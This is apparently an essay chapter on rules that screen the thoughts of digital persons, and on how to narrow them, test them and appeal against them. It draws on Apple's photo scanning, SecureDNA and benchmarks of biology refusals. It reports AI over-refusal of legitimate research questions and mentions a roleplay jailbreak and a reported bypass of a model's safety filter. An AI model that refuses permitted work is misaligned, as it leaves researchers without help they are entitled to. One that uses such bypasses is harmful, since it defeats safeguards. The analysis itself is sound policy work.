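When H, the size of the catastrophe, is large enough, c becomes negligible and H cancels from both sides. The comparison then depends only on whether q is more than about 526,000 times as large as s, so pointing to a still greater disaster adds nothing to the argument.

For example, suppose that one missed violation in 10 million ends in catastrophe. The narrow rule misses 69,350 more violations a year than the broad one, so it would allow one extra catastrophe about every 144 years. The broad rule would block about 36 billion more legitimate thoughts a year. If those thoughts included work that would have prevented one catastrophe every 144 years, the broad rule would have no advantage. Nobody knows whether they would, but it is much more likely than if the blocked thoughts were picked at random, because the predicate flags the people who think most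 about the danger.

Something similar happened in American virology in October 2014, when the government paused its funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, because an accident could start a pandemic. The pause stopped about twenty projects, including efforts to develop laboratory animals that could catch MERS, which scientists needed for testing drugs and vaccines. The National Institutes of Health later let roughly half of the projects resume.

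The critics of those experiments had a point that supports broad rules. Some well-meant research is dangerous, because a virus can escape from a careful laboratory and a published method can help an attacker. So s should be the harm the blocked thoughts would have prevented minus the harm they would have caused, which may be zero or negative for some subjects. This objection is stronger against publishing and experimenting than against thinking, because thinking alone cannot cause a laboratory leak.

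The ratio also differs by subject. In cryptography, whoever finds a weakness first can warn everyone to replace the cipher, so s may be close to or even above q, and a broad rule would make disaster more likely. Much of the defence against nerve agents relies on masks, detectors and antidotes that don't depend on new discoveries about the weapon, so a blocked thought is less likely to matter and a wider margin is easier to justify. A broad rule against mindcrime, like Metzinger's moratorium, would stop the research that could narrow it, so the rule's 100 million daily mistakes would continue.

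## Narrowing the predicate and what each narrowing lets through

A rule-maker can keep the rule and reduce its false positives by adding a condition to the predicate, so that it flags a thought only when the old test and the new condition both point to a violation. The narrower predicate can't catch any violation that the old one missed, and it will usually miss a few that the old one caught. The useful measure is how many false positives the condition removes for each extra violation it lets through.

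The number of false positives removed for each extra miss depends heavily on the starting predicate. Suppose a second test flags 90 per cent of violations and 1 per cent of harmless thoughts, independently of the first. Adding it to the broad predicate of the invented society cuts false positives from 100 million a day to 1 million and violations caught from 990 to 891, which removes a million false positives for each extra miss. Adding it to the narrow predicate cuts false positives from 10,000 to 100 and violations caught from 800 to 720, which removes about 124 for each extra miss. For someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 false positives, the test is worth adding to the broad predicate but not to the narrow one.

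The figures hold only if the violator doesn't try to meet the new condition. In practice he will, so a good condition is easy for a legitimate thinker to meet but impossible for a violator to meet without giving up the harm.

### Carve-outs by description

Anthropic made an exception by description when it rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology filter, which helped patients, students and clinicians. A similar exception could allow the historian's chapters on the politics of the nerve-agent programme, the novelist's scene if it is plainly invented, and the ethicist's reasoning about suffering in general terms.

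Anyone can read the rule and copy the form it excuses, so the risk depends on whether text in that form can still cause the harm. If a rule excuses accounts that leave out quantities and conditions, a poisoner who complies ends up with nothing he can use. If it excuses historical accounts, he can put a complete recipe inside a history. An exception for fiction is fairly safe in a rule against depicting cruelty, because an imagined beating hurts nobody unless the character is itself a mind. In a rule against weapon designs it is dangerous, because a recipe spoken by a character works as well as one in a manual. In 2023 people got chatbots to explain how to make napalm by asking them to play a dead grandmother who used to talk about it at bedtime.

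Real researchers can be just as hard to classify. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had banned accounts linked to scientists who had disguised the purpose of their research (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). One of them had asked Claude in May for help with a grant application. The proposed experiments would have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful to animals, which can be a step towards a vaccine. Anthropic said that it could not tell whether the purpose was legitimate. Part of its concern was about the institution rather than the biology, because the work was to take place at a military research institute. The case does not prove that any of these scientists was a violator. But an honest scientist and a weapons developer could submit nearly the same application, and no description of honest applications would separate them.

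A digital person has to think in the excused form, not just write in it, and that is probably harder to fake for long. But he can copy himself and try a different disguise in each copy. Keeping the description secret would slow him down, but then the historian could not know what she may think about.

### Intention as well as content

Criminal law often narrows a broad prohibition by adding a mental element, a requirement about what the defendant knew, believed or intended. After the Supreme Court struck down the ban on artificial images in 2002, Congress passed a law against offering or requesting sexual images of children, even if no such image existed. Michael Williams broke it by offering pictures to an undercover agent in an internet chat room. An appeals court held the law overbroad, but the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in *United States v. Williams* (2008).

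Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion relied largely on the mental elements. The defendant must act knowingly, and must speak in a way that either reflects a belief that the material shows a real child or is intended to create that belief in someone else. Scalia read the first alternative to require both that the speaker actually hold the belief and that his words or acts show it. Someone who offers a lawful artificial image and describes it as artificial therefore commits no offence under the part of the law about real children.

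In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Court found an intent requirement that Congress had not spelled out. Hansen had taken money from hundreds of noncitizens for a nonexistent route to citizenship through adult adoption. The statute forbade encouraging or inducing a noncitizen to enter or stay in the country unlawfully. Read in the ordinary way, it would cover a woman who tells her grandson she hopes he will stay. The majority instead gave the verbs their meaning in the criminal law of solicitation and facilitation, which requires an intention to bring about a particular unlawful act. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that this rewrote the statute. Either way, a machine applies a predicate as written, so the author has to write the intention in.

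Scalia did not think that mental elements made a law vague, since courts and juries routinely judge knowledge, belief and intent from people's words and conduct. A trace contains far more evidence than a jury ever sees, but none of it is labelled as knowledge, belief or intent. The most promising guide to identifying intent is the American philosopher Michael Bratman's account in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argues that an intention, unlike even a strong wish, controls conduct, resists reconsideration, and sets problems for further planning, such as how to find the money or which day to choose.

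Some of this would leave a pattern in the trace. A real plan draws on the thinker's own resources and changes her own calendar. A historian reconstructing a production schedule uses the dates and supplies of a programme that has ended, and nothing in her own week changes. A novelist whose torturer decides to return on Tuesday doesn't change her own plans for that day. A predicate could therefore check whether the flagged design feeds into the parts of the mind that govern action. Somebody would first have to find those parts in each kind of mind, and no one has tested such a predicate.

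If the condition worked, it would free the historian and the novelist. It would also let through a person who works out the chemistry from curiosity and decides a year later to use it, as well as a plot divided between two copies of a poisoner, one thinking only about the chemistry and the other only about the victims. Neither copy would be flagged, because each has only half of the violation.

A mindcrime rule that requires an intention to cause suffering permits the ethicist's thinking even when her model is in agony. A weaker mental element from the law might help. The statute in *Hansen* also covers people who act in reckless disregard of the facts, and a mindcrime rule could likewise flag anyone who knowingly takes a serious risk of creating a mind that suffers. But that rule would flag the ethicist, who has thought carefully about the risk, and miss a careless programmer who has never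 considered it. Courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if he knew it, but a predicate would have to detect the deliberate avoidance in a trace, and a mind that habitually doesn't ask may leave little evidence of it.

### Acting only when flags accumulate

In August 2021 Apple announced a system for finding known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people back up to iCloud. A single match would reveal nothing, and the system would act only when an account had about 30 matches.

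In the system Apple (2021) describes, the phone computes a perceptual hash of each photo, a fingerprint that survives resizing and cropping, and compares it in disguised form with an encrypted list of known images. The phone then attaches the encrypted result to the upload. It can't determine whether the photo matched, and the server can't read the result until the account passes the threshold.

The threshold relies on secret sharing, as Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains. Each match gives the server one share of a key. Suppose the key is 5 and two shares are enough to recover it. The phone picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as y = 5 + 3x, and each share is a point on that line. One point, (1, 8), doesn't reveal the key, because a line through it can cross the axis at any height. With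 a second point, (2, 11), the server can work out the line and find the 5. To require 30 matches, the phone uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine.

A server that received only 12 shares could still count them, so Apple's phones would add false matches to obscure the real number. Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* criticizes the design for promising that the server will have "some uncertainty" about the number without saying how much.

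Apple aimed for a less than one-in-a-trillion chance of wrongly flagging any given account. In its tests, 3 of 100 million ordinary photographs and none of about 500,000 pornographic images of adults matched falsely. To be cautious, Apple assumed an error rate of one in a million, about 33 times the rate it had measured. At that rate, if the errors were independent, even a library of 5.7 million photos would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching 30 false matches.

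The weak point of the calculation is its assumption of independence, since thirty nearly identical photos of one scene are in effect a single test run thirty times. Apple therefore planned to check the matching images with a second, different hash and then have a person look at low-resolution copies before reporting anyone. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, points out that the copies have to be clear enough for a person to recognise, so the owner of an account that crosses the threshold loses real privacy. The blog also notes that Apple had chosen not to scan photos that never leave the phone, but nothing in the design prevented it from doing so. After wide criticism, Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, so nobody knows how close it would have come to one in a trillion.

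A version for thought could build on Gopalakrishna's commitments. For each stretch of thought, the digital person commits to 1 if a test flags it and to 0 if not, and proves that she did so honestly. Anyone can add up the commitments without opening them, and each new compliance proof shows that the hidden total is still below 30. She would know her own total, though, so a violator could stop at 29. Apple's system prevents this by hiding the result from the phone, which would also keep a chemist from using the flags to find out whether a design works. But a person can't contest a flag she doesn't know about.

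Under the narrow predicate, a specialist who studies weapons, cruelty or suffering receives about 3.65 false positives a year. If the false positives never expired, she would reach the threshold of 30 in about eight years. If each expired after a year and they occurred independently, she would almost never reach it. Under the broad predicate, she would reach it in about seven hours. The threshold therefore protects all three thinkers from scattered errors, but it does not protect the historian who reads one production sheet forty times.

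A threshold of 30 violations also lets through the first 29. That may be tolerable for a collection of images, where each picture adds to the harm and a large collection is strong evidence of intent. It makes little sense for workable weapon designs, because one design is enough to do the harm, and for torture it would permit 29 victims. If a person can be copied, all the copies would have to share one total, because a thousand copies that each started from zero could commit 29,000 violations without breaking the rule.

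### Credentials

A credential lets certain people think what the predicate would otherwise flag. AI companies widely adopted this method in 2026. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to several Claude models with safeguards that permit more biology. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security teams. The company's generally available models block most security work because the skills used to find and repair a weakness can also be used to exploit it.

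Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, explains the reasoning behind such schemes. A vaccine researcher or an attacker might ask which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise, and the wording can't show which of them is asking. Users can also invent a background story. Wybitul therefore proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories and attaching a check to each. An identity check costing under two dollars might suffice for moderately risky knowledge, while the most dangerous knowledge might require a government biosafety certificate.

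If a provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, no legitimate user is worse off, since each can still accept the refusal. This is a strong argument, and it also applies to digital persons whose thoughts a predicate already halts. But it does not cover the other purpose of Wybitul's scheme, which is to stop attackers from splitting a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts, because the provider would then have to demand credentials for parts that are now open to everyone. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. But the same virologists ask those questions every day, so the average understates their burden, as it did for the million specialists.

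Wybitul also suggests storing sensitive knowledge in separate modules of an AI model and stopping the model if an unauthorised user's question activates one. The equivalent in a digital person would be a lock on part of her memory.

The weapons historian may have trouble qualifying. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards obstruct some researchers doing beneficial work. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers a plan to principal investigators at academic or nonprofit institutions, who may add their lab members. Howard Morland was a freelance writer with no laboratory. Rizwaan Sabir was a postgraduate, but his university might not have vouched for him, since it said the manual he was arrested over had no place in his studies. Wybitul recognises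 the problem for researchers in countries without the right certificates and suggests manual approval in the meantime.

Novelists aren't licensed, and few would want to be. England required printers to get approval for books until 1695, and requiring a credential to imagine cruelty would bring that system back at an earlier stage of writing. A university ethics committee might give the ethicist a credential, but her qualifications wouldn't lessen the suffering of the mind she creates.

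Some credentials authorise only a specific task. In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies to test whether models can generate images of child abuse. Without this authorisation, a tester who got a model to generate such an image would commit the offence that the test was meant to prevent. This is easier to justify than a general licence because it permits one specified act for one purpose.

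Someone with valid credentials may be the one who breaks the rule. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a verification scheme would have given full access to someone like him. Credentials can also be stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports misuse through stolen customer credentials, which the company says is hard to detect without monitoring traffic, and a regime built on compliance proofs has given up that monitoring.

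The effect of exempting specialists depends heavily on how well they are vetted. Suppose again that the million specialists commit half of the violations and receive all 10,000 of the narrow predicate's daily false positives. Exempting every specialist would remove all the false positives and let through 400 more violations a day, or one for every 25 false positives removed. If vetting instead gave licences to 80 per cent of the honest specialists and to those responsible for 10 per cent of the specialists' violations, it would remove 8,000 false positives a day and let through 40 more violations, or one for every 200. None of the companies has published the figures needed to work out its real ratio.

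Digital persons could at least hold credentials privately, because a zero-knowledge proof can show that someone has a valid licence without revealing whose it is. This would answer Wybitul's worry that verification ties every question to a name. The licence would also have to specify how many copies of its holder it covers.

### Short lists with exact matching

A rule-maker can also replace a test for a whole category with a search for particular items. A good example comes from companies that make DNA to order, which need to avoid supplying the genes of dangerous viruses. *A System Capable of Verifiably and Privately Screening Global DNA Synthesis* (2024), by Carsten Baum and colleagues, describes SecureDNA, a system that checks orders as short as 30 base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, against a list of hazards and their predicted variants.

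Neither side can reveal its data, because the orders may be trade secrets and the list could serve as a guide for attackers. The customer's software turns each 30-letter piece x into a number H(x) and raises it to a secret random power r. A group of servers then raises the result to a secret power k without seeing x. The customer's software removes r, which leaves H(x)ᵏ, and the system looks for that value in a list already scrambled with the same k. Each server holds only part of k, so none of them can unscramble the list alone.

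Baum and colleagues ran the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA from providers in the United States, Europe and China, and found that false alarms were rare. This is largely because there are about a billion billion possible sequences of 30 letters. If the list held a billion of them, an order for 67 million random letters would have only about a 6 per cent chance of even one accidental match. Real genes are not random, and harmless organisms share stretches with dangerous ones, so the makers of a list also have to leave out entries that occur in harmless DNA. The system's main gap is that it can't recognise a hazard that is neither on the list nor close to anything on it.

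A similar rule about thought would not restrict the novelist or the ethicist, and would restrict the historian only when she reads a listed document. For that, she could use a credential limited to that document, much as SecureDNA lets authorised laboratories present an exemption certificate. But exact matching suits DNA because an attacker can change a sequence only so far before it stops functioning. Anyone can put the thought of a weapon into other words, which exact matching could miss.

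Lists would work better for protecting particular people. Someone who steals a digital person to torment her has to start from her file, and a governed computer could compare a fingerprint of every mind it launches with a list of people who have not consented to being copied. A thief could alter the file slightly first, so the list would need fingerprints that still match after small changes, like those Apple used for photos. This rule would stop a serious form of mindcrime and forbid almost no legitimate thinking, but it would not protect a victim the tormentor had invented.

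A secret list also creates a danger, since whoever controls it can add anything. Apple assumed that an organisation supplying entries for its list might include a wrong one by mistake or under pressure. It planned to use only entries that at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had submitted independently, to publish a fingerprint of the whole list, and to let auditors check it. A similar system for thoughts would need all of these protections and a defence against planted matches. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had built pairs of different images that had the same hash under Apple's system. Anyone who knew an entry on a list of forbidden text could halt a reader by hiding that entry in a letter.

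### An excuse inside the proof

The thinker's compliance proof might instead show that her trace either passes the strict test or meets the conditions of an exception, without revealing whether she needed an exception or which one.

Gopalakrishna describes the technique, which cryptographers call OR-composition. In many zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier sends a random challenge that the prover can answer only if her statement is true or she knew the challenge beforehand. For an either-or statement, she must answer two challenges that add up to the verifier's number, subtracting, say, 101 whenever the sum reaches 101 or more. Suppose that she qualifies for the excuse but fails the strict test. She chooses 60 in advance as the challenge for the strict test and prepares a fake answer. The verifier then sends 17, so the other challenge has to be 58, since 60 + 58 is 118, and 118 − 101 is 17.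 She could not have prepared for 58, but she can answer it because she does qualify for the excuse. The verifier sees valid answers to two challenges with the right sum and can't tell which challenge she chose. Real systems replace 101 with a number far too large for guessing to work.

The excuse has to be something a machine can check, so good intentions can't serve as one. The historian could prove that her passage quotes a document bearing an archive's digital signature. The ethicist could prove that her model belongs to a class of programs that a nonperson predicate has cleared. The novelist could prove that she put the scene together step by step in her own imagination and did not copy it from a recording.

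As with the client's order, the proof doesn't show that its inputs are true. To address this, Gopalakrishna ties the proof to a certificate from secure hardware, so that one check shows both that the predicate holds and that a specific program read the data from its source. Gopalakrishna tested the design only with a mock authority issuing the certificates. Even a real authority would confirm only where the historian's document came from, not who was reading it, so a poisoner who reads a genuine document in a genuine archive would have the same excuse.

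The excuse adds computation because the proof has to cover both tests, whichever one the thinker passes. By the earlier figures, a full proof with a modest classifier takes 49.5 times as much computation as the thought. If checking the excuse takes half as much computation as the thought, that rises to 72 times. Where the computer attests to its own records and only the predicate needs a proof, it rises from 4.5 times to 27. Everyone has to do the extra computation, including people who never need an excuse, because if only the historian's proof were longer, its length would reveal that she had used one.

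The predicate also shifts the burden of proof. Under the British terrorism law, a defendant only has to raise a reasonable excuse, and the prosecution must then disprove it. The digital historian has to prove hers completely, to a machine, before she may continue. If the archive never signed its papers, or has closed, she has a true excuse that she can't prove, and the predicate blocks her as it would someone with no excuse. Defenders of the method can reply that she is still better off than under the same rule with no provision for excuses. That is true if the rule-maker would have kept the strict test anyway, but being able to allow excuses may also tempt the rule-maker to widen that test.

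A sealed second stage leaves her less work. When the first predicate flags a thought, a more thorough program examines it inside an isolated part of the computer and releases only a yes or a no, much like Bostrom and Shulman's inspector who forgets the visit. Since the program follows fixed rules and consults nobody, it avoids the problem Chiesa and colleagues found with outside judgement. The narrow predicate flags about 10,800 of a trillion thoughts a day, so a second stage that needed a million times as much computation as each thought would add only about 1 per cent to the society's total. Proving each run at Solberg's rate would raise that to nearly half. If the broad predicate did the flagging, the second stage alone would take about a hundred times as much computation as all the thinking in the society.

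A stretch of thought lasts about 86 seconds in the invented society, so a check that took a million times as much computation would occupy a thousand computers like the historian's for a day. At 3.65 flags a year, she would still lose less than four days a year to waiting, which many people would accept in place of a ban. A second stage for suffering has a worse problem, because a program that thorough might have to model the suspected victim closely enough to create another victim.

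A rule-maker can combine these methods, such as by adding credentials to a list or a second stage to a threshold, but each added condition can let more violations through.

| Narrowing | Whom it frees | What it lets through | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carve-out by description | All three, for work that fits the description | Harm in the excused form | 85 per cent fewer biology fallbacks on Fable 5; no published miss rate |
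| Intention as well as content | Historian and novelist; the ethicist even if her model suffers | Later plans, plots divided between copies, suffering caused by curiosity | Long use in courts; no test on traces |
| Accumulation threshold | All three, from scattered errors | Up to 29 violations per total | Apple's tests; never used on real accounts |
| Credential | Historians and ethicists with an institution behind them | Licensed violators and thieves | Programmes in operation; no published rate of misuse |
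| Short list, exact matching | Novelist and ethicist; historian outside listed documents | Anything new or reworded | SecureDNA's 67 million base pairs; 3 false matches in Apple's 100 million photos |
| Excuse inside the proof | Anyone whose excuse a machine can check | Violators with a true excuse, or false data with a valid signature | Working proofs of simple statements; none about a mind |

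## Testing a predicate before adoption and correcting it afterwards

The error rates in the invented society were assumptions. A real rule-maker would have to measure them, preferably before the rule stops anyone. The governed computers could apply the predicate to everyone's thinking for a few weeks and count the flags without stopping any thoughts.

Nobody would have to read the flagged thoughts to estimate the number of false positives, because almost every flag is one. Counting every flag on a specialist as a mistake would overstate the narrow predicate's false positives by only 4 per cent. But a count doesn't show what triggered the predicate or what it missed, so the rule-maker also needs cases chosen to reveal both.

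### Samples by profession, and harmless twins

The legitimate cases should come from people who work near the forbidden subject, such as toxicologists, historians, crime novelists, war reporters, hospice nurses and ethicists. Members of each profession should pick the cases and include unfinished work, because the predicate has to classify that too, and a historian's rough notes on why a plant failed look more like a poisoner's notes than her published chapter does.

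Each harmful case needs a harmless counterpart that differs only in what makes the first one harmful. A plan for an attack might be paired with an emergency planner's exercise that uses the same place and timetable. A scene whose character really suffers would be paired with the same scene in which the suffering is only depicted. A predicate that flags both cases in a pair is responding to something they share, probably the subject. An average error rate over millions of thoughts on unrelated subjects would hide this.

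No predicate will distinguish the members of some pairs, such as the two identical copies of the historian. Mindcrime is also hard to test, but for a different reason. The harmful twin would contain a victim, so creating it would itself be a crime. Testers could use stored traces of past crimes, which a simple predicate can check without running the victim again, but those traces would not include new kinds of victim.

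### Two paired benchmarks for biology

Developers of AI models already have tests of this sort. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested 52 models on 542 questions that fifteen experts wrote by hand. A model should refuse 398 of them when a member of the public asks, and should always answer the other 144, many of which are deliberately close to the dangerous ones. The researchers asked each question ten times, and three other models voted on whether each reply contained what the user wanted.

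The models refused between 5.6 and 96.4 per cent of the dangerous questions. Most answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most dangerous questions, also wrongly refused 23.7 per cent of the harmless ones. Its mistakes clustered near the boundary. Four models took the test again on 2 July 2026, only weeks after their first run:

| Model | Dangerous questions refused, first run | Second run |
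|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Answers to the harmless questions shifted by no more than about two percentage points, so Gemini became much stricter with almost no effect on harmless users. A compliance proof has the advantage that it can specify the exact predicate used, so the operator could not replace a tested predicate with an untested one unnoticed.

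The benchmark's harmful and harmless questions are not closely matched. The harmless ones are generally shorter and less practical, so a filter that flagged long, practical questions would score fairly well. Also, 149 of the dangerous questions concern research that Marshall and colleagues would open to verified scientists. If a model refuses a real vaccine researcher who asks one of these, the refusal counts as a success on the benchmark, even though her work is legitimate.

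*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on longer tasks with attached data. Its 61 routine tasks come from published research, and its 46 red-team tasks look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. One routine task is a request for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which antivenom researchers look for. One red-team task is a request for help producing a protein from an attached file, and only an agent that examines the file will find that the protein is toxic.

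Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks. In such a sample, the likelihood ratio L of a refusal is below 1, so a refusal is weak evidence that the request was harmless. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the combinations, which suggests that the systems differed mainly in how readily they refused.

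Most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model began to reason. When asked instead to judge whether a task was safe, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught 14.5 to 19.6 per cent of the concealed hazards, up from 13 per cent. This gain is based on few cases because the filters blocked so many tasks.

The companies that made the benchmark, LatchBio and American Wetware, work with AI in biology, so they have a commercial interest in fewer refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes co-author Patrick Boyle of American Wetware calling his daily experience with frontier AI "one of frustration". The design also favours their conclusion, since the routine tasks are full of alarming words and the hazardous ones avoid them, though an attacker would avoid such words too.

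The same filter can score well or badly depending on the test cases. Claude Opus models refused about 95 per cent of BioTIER's openly dangerous questions, but at most 62 per cent of those that concealed the danger. A rule-maker should therefore let both people who worry about violations and people who worry about being flagged write test cases, and publish the results for each set separately.

### How many samples are enough

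A predicate that flags none of n legitimate samples may still have a false positive rate above zero. If that rate is f and the samples are independent, the chance of no flags is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about e⁻ⁿᶠ when f is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when nf is about 3, so with 95 per cent confidence the rate is below about 3/n.

A model that answered all 144 of BioTIER's harmless questions could still refuse about 2 per cent of similar questions. Asking each question ten times doesn't give 1,440 independent samples.

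To show that a predicate wrongly flags fewer than one legitimate thought in 100 million, the rate of the narrow predicate, the rule-maker needs 300 million legitimate samples without a flag. If all the false positives fall on specialists, who do a thousandth of the thinking, that rate amounts to one in 100,000 of their legitimate thoughts. Showing that their rate is below that takes only 300,000 legitimate samples from specialists without a flag. Testing specialists also gives them a guarantee that the average for everyone can't, so they are the people to test.

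A predicate whose rate only just meets the standard has a 5 per cent chance of passing, which requires getting through 300,000 samples without a flag. One with a tenth of that rate passes about 74 per cent of the time. The rule-maker could allow one flag, but would then need about 474,000 samples to establish the same limit.

Three hundred specialists would produce 300,000 stretches of thought in a day, but one specialist's thoughts during a day spent on one production sheet are closer to a single sample than to a thousand. It would be better to take one stretch from each of 300,000 people, but small professions don't have that many. If only 200 people study the history of nerve agents and each supplies one independent sample, a perfect result shows only that the rate is below 1.5 per cent, which is 1,500 times the standard. Even a careful rule-maker could not promise the historian that the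 predicate will rarely stop her, so she would have to rely on the twins and on what happens after a mistake.

### Errors that leave no flag

The studies of Wikipedia readers and writers suggest that people avoid some subjects when they believe someone is watching. A sample taken after a rule comes into force won't include the thoughts people have given up, so the rule-maker should collect samples before announcing the rule and keep them for later tests. Even these samples will leave out subjects that nobody had yet thought of studying.

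Other errors go uncounted because the thinker never learns of them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with limits on help with developing frontier AI models. Users were notified when its biology and cybersecurity filters intervened, but not when these limits did. According to the original document, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the model would keep answering while the company made it less effective, for example by altering the request or adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1 per cent of the traffic, the limits would have affected 30 per cent of their requests.

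After an outcry, Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day and said it would visibly send flagged requests to a less capable model (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The company apologised, but its statement, which Willison also reproduced, gave a serious reason for having hidden the limits. It said that users can probe a visible limit, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives.

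Anyone who wrote a predicate for thought would face the same choice between showing flags and hiding them. A violator who sees each flag can learn where the boundary lies, and the rule-maker may widen the margin in response. Hiding the flags is still worse, because nobody outside can check the claim that mistakes are rare. A researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 could not tell whether the question was hard for the model or Anthropic had weakened the model. A digital historian whose thinking had been dulled in this way might decide that she was tired, or not clever enough for the problem, and drop the chapter.

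Secretly tampering with a mind may also distress it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The released version did not increase measured distress. Nobody knows whether the model felt anything, but a digital person might well feel such distress.

A digital person could demand a cryptographic proof, of the kind FlashProve makes for AI models, that her own program had run unaltered. She should send the proof to a friend on another computer to check, since whoever tampered with her thinking might also have tampered with her ability to check proofs.

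### What an appeal reveals

Suppose the predicate stops the historian, she learns of it, and she appeals. To show that her thought was legitimate, she has to reveal it to someone, along with enough of the surrounding work to make sense of it. The compliance proof was meant to keep all of this private. She loses that privacy because of the predicate's mistake, while people it never flags keep theirs.

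Staying silent can also make an innocent person look more suspicious. The narrow predicate flags 10,000 innocent specialists and 400 violators each day. If 80 per cent of the innocent specialists appeal and clear their names, and no violator dares to appeal, 2,000 innocent people and 400 violators remain. The chance that a silent person is a violator rises from one in 26 to one in six. The novelist who won't show anyone a draft about her brother now looks more suspicious because others showed theirs.

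Companies have the same difficulty with their filters. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days when it launched Fable 5, partly to reduce false positives, SecurityBrief Asia reports. It has since offered some business customers an arrangement in which they will store the records themselves and by default carry out any human review, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. A digital person could likewise keep the record and choose a reviewer from an approved list, perhaps a colleague who understands nerve agents. Friendly reviewers would be easier to fool or bribe, so the regime would have to check some of their decisions.

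**Sealed review** works like the sealed second stage, except that a reviewer instead of a program reads the thought and signs the yes or no. This protects the thinker from everyone except the reviewer. If the reviewer is also a digital person, a copy of her could do the reading, but somebody must then erase what the copy learned or keep the copy confined, and the copy may object to either. At half an hour per flag and eight hours a day, the narrow predicate needs about 675 reviewers and the broad one more than six million.

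**Compensation.** The regime compensates everyone it flags unless it later proves a violation, so nobody has to reveal anything to collect. The payment could be extra computing power, which would let the historian run faster and make up the lost time but would not restore the blocked thought. Compensation would also make the rule-maker bear a loss from false positives, which it otherwise hardly notices. Some violators would collect too, and people might trigger the predicate on purpose to get the payment, so it should be worth slightly less than what they lose from the halt.

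Under **clearing by default**, a flagged thought resumes after a deadline unless a reviewer has found a violation. Somebody still has to read a thought to stop it permanently, but a backlog can no longer block legitimate thoughts indefinitely. It can, however, let violations through. If reviewers handle 5,000 of the narrow predicate's 10,800 daily flags, chosen at random, the other 5,800 thoughts resume, and about 430 of them are violations. Violators could also create a backlog by deliberately triggering flags from thousands of copies of themselves, so all copies of a person should share one place in the queue.

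The right remedy depends on the harm. For dangerous knowledge, clearing a thought by default is reasonable, because the regime can still check what leaves the mind. For mindcrime, clearing by default could restart a torture session because the review office was short of staff. The regime should instead keep the suspected victim paused and let the thinker carry on with everything else. That would work for the ethicist, whose model runs separately. Only a quick review would help the novelist, because her character is part of her own thinking. If the review cleared her, the regime should at least compensate her.

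### How a rule widens

A predicate that passed its tests may still change after adoption. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had reported a way round its cybersecurity filter. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls. The company had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

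Anthropic described the bypass as minor because weaker models could do the same things and the technique had reached only into the filter's safety margin. The company still widened the filter. Its model was offline and a government was waiting, so it had strong reason to fix the miss quickly, while the new false positives affected programmers who mostly saw a notice and a weaker answer.

Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale that rates such discoveries by how much new capability a bypass provides, how many different tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how hard it is to find. A similar scale would help a society with compliance proofs reserve emergency changes for serious gaps. The June bypass would score low on new capability, so an emergency change would have been hard to justify on that ground.

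The widening lasted until September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with a cybersecurity filter that triggers about 60 per cent less often in an average coding session. Competition probably helped, since a programmer who tires of false alarms can switch to another company's model. A digital person on a governed computer has no such alternative, so a regime would have to build in some other pressure to narrow its rules.

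### Expiry, published rates and amendments

An expiry date provides some of that pressure by making the rule-maker justify the rule again. But the rule-maker also has to specify what happens when the rule lapses. If the computers refuse any thought without a current proof, and no predicate is in force, nobody can think, so thoughts should pass when a predicate expires. The rule-maker should also bar the operator from enforcing an expired test under a different name. When the European exception for message scanning lapsed in April 2026, the companies continued on other legal grounds.

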